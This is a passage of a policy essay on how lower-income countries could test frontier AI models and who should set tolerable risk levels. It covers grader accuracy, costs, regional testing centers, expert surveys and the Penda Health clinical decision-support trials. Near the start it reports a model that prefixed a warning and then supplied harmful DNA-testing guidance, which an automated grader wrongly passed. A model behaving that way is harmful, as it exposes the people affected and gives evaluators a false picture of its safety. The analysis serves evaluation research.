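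The grader and the human reviewer disagreed most often because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair he had from a named man. The model mentioned possible legal problems but also explained what the hair would need for the test to work. The human reviewer rejected the answer but the grader accepted it, a kind of mistake that makes a model look safer than it is.

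Let $s$ be the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose that $f$ is 2% in two languages, but the grader catches 90% of unsafe answers in the first and 60% in the second. A measured rate of 6.4% then means a true rate of 5% in the first language and 7.6% in the second. Missed answers also raise the number of trials needed. If the grader catches 60% of unsafe answers, 300 trials without a flag support a limit of about 1.7% on the true rate, and the ministry would need 500 such trials to support a limit of 1%.

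Testers can correct the measured rate if they know $s$ and $f$ for each language. But when failures are rare, an ordinary test produces too few unsafe answers to estimate $s$, so testers would need a separate set of answers that native speakers had already judged unsafe.

They would also have to recheck the grader for each new kind of task. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the automated graders in the later test of AI agents were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had not been among the worst languages in the first test. Gaikwad also cites a finding that safety filters built mainly for English become much less accurate when people fully adapt the prompts to African languages.

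### Who could run the tests, and at what cost

Few countries seem ready to do this work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, rates how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. In technical safety and evaluation, 34% of the ratings were in the top two tiers, which indicate relatively stable arrangements, compared with 51% for laws and institutions. Fewer than 40% of the countries had such arrangements for red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. Only 5 of the 24 had them for limiting the risks of deploying a model.

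Thirteen of the countries are high-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are lower-middle-income or low-income. The researchers chose countries partly by how much public information was available, and they warn against applying the results to other countries. Countries that publish too little to assess are probably no better prepared on average. The ratings also reflect documented arrangements, so a good rating doesn't prove that a country could run several hundred reliable trials in its own languages.

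Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a United Nations meeting in September that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years, according to the Rwandan news site KT Press. He called inclusion without this capacity "ceremonial". At the same meeting, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, asked for common methods of evaluating AI.

Ireri and colleagues blame part of the problem on cost, but their main example contains a mistake. They write that a project using 50 million output tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million tokens. The correct figure is $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, so they may have confused the yearly cost with the monthly one. Their footnote doesn't explain the calculation and cites only the website of Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and providers.

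The table applies their price to the fifty-context test, with no failures allowed. The tokens per trial and the review time are invented, and the costs exclude the text that testers send to the model.

| | 1% limit, 15,000 trials | 0.1% limit, 150,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1,000 tokens each | $150 | $1,500 |
| Agent tasks, 1 million tokens each | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Human review, 3 minutes per trial | 750 hours | 7,500 hours |

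For short questions, a ministry would spend far more on reviewers than on access to the model. For long agent tasks, running the model is itself expensive. Costs also rise in languages with little training data, because models give less useful output for the same money.

Testers could avoid token fees by running open models themselves. Ireri and colleagues estimate that refurbished equipment for the largest models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, and a setup for a medium-sized one costs $4,500 to $9,000. They suggest compressing models to run on cheaper computers, and using small models for easy cases so that only hard ones reach an expensive model. Both methods can weaken the comparison. A compressed model may behave differently from the one people use, and a small model that performs poorly in Hausa may filter out the cases that most need attention.

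Local tests also take time. Where health or infrastructure data is missing, researchers have to collect it first, and by then the developer may have released the model. Ireri and colleagues accept that evaluators will sometimes have to use faster, less accurate substitutes.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies have promised to do some of this testing themselves. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several Indian developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to evaluate AI on a subset of languages and cultural contexts, and to work with local groups on tests for underrepresented ones. Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) describes the framework as an attempt to move companies from broad pledges to measurable outcomes.

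The commitments are voluntary, and each company may choose its own tools, benchmarks and AI systems to test. One company could test a small model's Hindi grammar while another tested a frontier model's medical advice in Tamil. Both would have kept the promise, but nobody could compare the results. According to Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, the companies also promised that before the next summit, in Switzerland, they would publish statistics on how people use AI. That deadline does not cover the language tests, and it is unclear how much of this testing the companies have done since February.

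Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitments a big step forward but worry that companies will treat them as a box to check. They cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They also want tests to match the setting. If people in the Philippines use a model for advice on reproductive health, testers should ask about that subject and consider local social barriers. A general test in Tagalog would miss much of this. Context-specific tests would give a health ministry more information, but each new context needs its own trials.

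### Regional testing centers

Several countries could share the cost of one center. Orembo similarly prefers a regional institute to 54 national ones. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) propose that the Africa AI Council set up a permanent task force. They expect it to start work sooner than separate national efforts and to use money and experts more efficiently. The task force would help countries build their own safety units, which could later take over local testing. Nsengiyumva has since offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a host for shared tests.

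A center could save the most on work that doesn't depend on national borders. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same checked Kiswahili translation and the same set of unsafe answers for testing the grader. A center would need 6,000 clean trials to support a 1% limit in each of 20 languages, compared with 16,200 to support it separately in each of 54 countries. It could also plan repeat tests to control false alarms, which is difficult when each country runs its own program.

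National governments would still have to supply the local facts, because a Kiswahili test would not show how many people would die in each country if the model's advice were wrong.

A center would also need control over its tests. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and the three joint exercises that the international network of AI institutes has published. In the exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Canada, a rich country, had a role similar to Kenya's, so poverty alone doesn't explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether either country chose its role.

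In the 12 projects, African researchers who designed a test but depended on others for computing, data or access to models never had more than partial independence. This partly follows from how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, a center that relies on free credits from the companies it is testing has a real weakness.

Two smaller projects did better. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of grant-funded computing for one speech-recognition study. SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware and paid cloud services without outside funding, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size. These projects measured performance in local languages, which is much cheaper than testing whether an agent can break into a network. A regional center could reasonably begin with language tests and checks on automated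 graders, and reuse other institutes' measurements of abilities that don't vary by place.

The center would also need access to models before release. Without it, the center could warn its members about a model already in use, but couldn't tell them beforehand whether the model met their thresholds. None of the 12 benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented such access, so their evidence came after the developer had decided to release the model. Adan and colleagues recommend that partners in joint tests get direct access to models, lead part of the work and have the right to publish. They also call for funding over several years, since all 12 projects ran on temporary resources.

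## Who should set the level, and who bears its cost?

Testers can't work out how much failure people should accept just by measuring how often a model fails. That requires a judgement about $T_c$, the tolerable probability of severe loss in a given context. The judgement depends on what people gain from the model and whether those exposed to the danger have agreed to it, so it matters who makes the judgement.

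### What experts said about who should decide

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far experts agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey was sent to 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
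|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Companies currently write their own thresholds, and the law leaves much of the choice to them, so current practice is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Participants strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

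Participants also rated who should contribute advice. Research institutions scored highest at 1.43. People most affected by the risks scored 1.04, slightly below AI companies at 1.12, and the general public scored lowest at 0.66. Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to let specialists design cyber tests, but a nurse in Lilongwe doesn't need to know computer science to say how much danger her hospital should accept in return for better diagnoses.

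Participants wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonized (1.14). That counts against a separate level for each country, although countries could harmonize their methods and still choose different levels. Participants opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), but probably because they wanted separate thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). Schuett and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean how a developer releases a model, for example through a hosted service or as open weights. About two-thirds of the participants who completed the survey lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada.

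Participants moderately supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries, or a comparison of costs and benefits, with similar support for each. They were neutral about using the risks that people already accept in everyday life. That caution seems right, because a commuter who rides an unsafe minibus for lack of other transport hasn't shown that she finds the risk reasonable.

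The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held a related discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants thought thresholds involve many value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, researchers and the public to stay involved in setting them. They also warned against applying one standard to every domain, since autonomous AI is new, while cybercrime is familiar. This warning was about types of risk rather than countries, and none of the organizations named in the account represents a poorer country.

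*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI. The smallest consists of the EU and ten mostly rich countries, which were the first to sign the Seoul Declaration. The second adds China. The largest is the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating members in August 2024, including Brazil and India.

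The paper recommends the smallest group for safety thresholds, because its members have similar values and attitudes to risk and can act quickly. It rates that group high on expertise but low on legitimacy. It recommends the worldwide committee for shared terminology and for standards that let systems work together, where broad participation matters more than speed. The committee typically revises its standards only every five years.

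This gives the decision that depends most on values to the group with the weakest claim to decide for others. That would be reasonable if the thresholds applied only to the countries that wrote them. But under the paper's proposal, other countries would be expected to take the standards as a model, and the group could later submit them to ISO and IEC. Malawi might then end up with a threshold based on how much risk Canada and Japan will accept. It would be better for the expert group to write the tests and for a body that includes the most exposed countries to choose how much risk to tolerate.

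### What strictness costs a clinic

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) calls for adequate safety margins and for erring on the side of safety when data are limited. That is sensible if withholding a model does little harm, but where health workers are scarce, withholding one could lead to deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. If an imperfect model is withheld, people who can't reach a clinical officer may get no care at all.

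The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, though it concerns a different comparison, between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of a patient's electronic record and shows a green, yellow or red signal as the clinician works. Clinicians must read a red warning but may overrule it.

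Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The total in the abstract is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI tool and 49% with it. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

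OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, selected the reviewers and employed seven of the 18 authors. Hiding the groups from the reviewers reduces the risk of bias, but OpenAI still had a large part in measuring the benefits of a product it has to sell.

A later randomized trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, focused on patients' health. It was one of the first trials of generative AI to do so, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days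 for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but it was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and considered about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could reliably detect only a large effect.

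These results don't show how much patients elsewhere would lose if a regulator withheld such a tool. Penda is a private, urban network with regular audits, so a poorly supported rural clinic might gain more. It might also gain less if it had no managers to coach clinicians in using the tool. Before such coaching began in the first study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinics may also have other options. An earlier Penda system with fixed rules, combined with other quality measures, raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

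Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its authority. An ethics committee, the counties and the national science commission approved the trial, but approving a study does not set a limit on how often the tool may be wrong.

### Why clinical benefits don't settle catastrophic risk

GPT-4o did poorly in the simulated network attack described at the start, so a capability threshold strict enough to hold back GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview would not have affected Penda's tool, which used GPT-4o. Penda chose that model partly for its speed, because clinicians needed warnings before they told patients what to do next. The model cost about four cents per patient in the trial, or roughly $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, excluding software and staff. Developers could therefore prevent some of the losses a strict threshold would cause clinics by keeping older models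 available to them.

That would help less if newer models saved many more patients, or if safeguards against biological weapons made models refuse ordinary questions about infections. Both are possible, and either would be a good reason to design safeguards and access rules more carefully. But a clinical trial still can't measure the risk that those safeguards are meant to reduce.

The trial's expert panel attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group. By the earlier formula, this result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 1,560. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of any size would not show whether someone outside the clinic could use the same model to build a weapon.

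A catastrophe can also kill people who never benefited from the model. Suppose a model would prevent 200 deaths a year in one country's clinics, but releasing it there would also add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people in that country and 2.9 million elsewhere. On average, the epidemic risk would add 10 deaths a year at home and 290 abroad. A government that counts only its own people would accept the model because it would save a net 190 of their lives a year, even though it would cause a net 100 deaths a year worldwide.

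If the chance of an epidemic were one in 100,000 instead, the world would save 170 lives a year on average. The decision depends on this probability, which no one can observe in a clinic, and on whether people consider a small chance of 3 million deaths worse than 300 deaths every year, as many would.

### When a local limit is looser

A government that can set its own limit can also loosen it in return for investment. For example, it might accept a riskier model because the developer promises a data center. The jobs would go to the capital, while the danger would fall on border districts with active armed groups, where residents might not have agreed to the risk.

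Putting a price on deaths can make such a bargain look efficient, as climate economists found in the 1990s. For the 1995 assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a team led by the economist David Pearce reviewed estimates of the damage from global warming. Some of the estimates priced a death in a rich country at $1.5 million and one in a poor country at a tenth of that or less.

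Prices for preventing a death are based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 10,000 people each pay $150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they spend $1.5 million to prevent one death on average. People with a tenth of the income might pay only $15 each, which gives a price of $150,000.

The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, attacked the estimates for treating poor people's lives as worth less, and India's government objected too. Pearce stood by the chapter. Governments approved a summary acknowledging that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries.

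Pricing lives by income can be reasonable, but only when the people who pay for protection are also the ones who receive it. A poor country that spent $1.5 million to prevent one death from flooding might have saved far more people with vaccines. Rich countries, however, had caused much of the warming, so the method made it look cheaper for them to harm people in poor countries.

An AI developer that converted all expected harm into dollars could make the same mistake. Suppose it must choose a rich country or a poor one for the first public release of a model, and it expects the release to cause 10 deaths in the rich country or 50 in the poor one. At the prices above, the damage would be $15 million in the rich country and $7.5 million in the poor one, so the developer would pick the poor country, where five times as many people would die. Measuring financial losses as a share of GDP avoids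 this, as long as evaluators count deaths separately.

### Equal counting and consent

A common minimum would limit how much protection a government could trade away. But negotiators could still undervalue some lives when choosing that minimum, so they would also need a rule for counting deaths.

The simplest rule is to count every death equally. If a death is valued at $1.5 million in one country and $150,000 in another where incomes are a tenth as high, economists can get the same result by giving each dollar of loss in the poorer country ten times the weight. Equal counting must also include the deaths a model prevents. If a medical model causes 50 deaths and prevents 200, a regulator that counts only the 50 gives no weight to the lives the model saved.

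Even so, equal counting treats 10 deaths among people who chose to use a model the same as 10 among people who never had a choice. Consent can distinguish the two, at least for some harms. In the Penda trial, for example, 322 eligible patients declined to take part. But no one can opt out of an epidemic or an attack on the national power grid, so governments have to consent on people's behalf. Requiring every government to agree would let any one of them block a model that would save lives in all the others, while a majority vote could impose the danger on the countries least able to cope.

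A workable compromise is to let the people exposed to a risk set the limit on it. Kenya could decide how many mistakes a medical tool may make in its clinics, because Kenyan patients would receive both the benefits and the errors. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, a body representing all the exposed countries would set the limit, and the least protected countries would need enough votes to prevent the others from overruling them.

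The same body could divide the burden among its members. If it chose a strict limit mainly to protect countries with weak hospitals, clinics in those countries might lose a useful tool, and richer members could pay for staff or a safer model to replace it. If it chose a looser limit, the countries that gained most could help the others strengthen their defenses. Such payments would be fair only if the poorer countries could refuse them. Otherwise, richer countries could again impose risks on poor people for little money.
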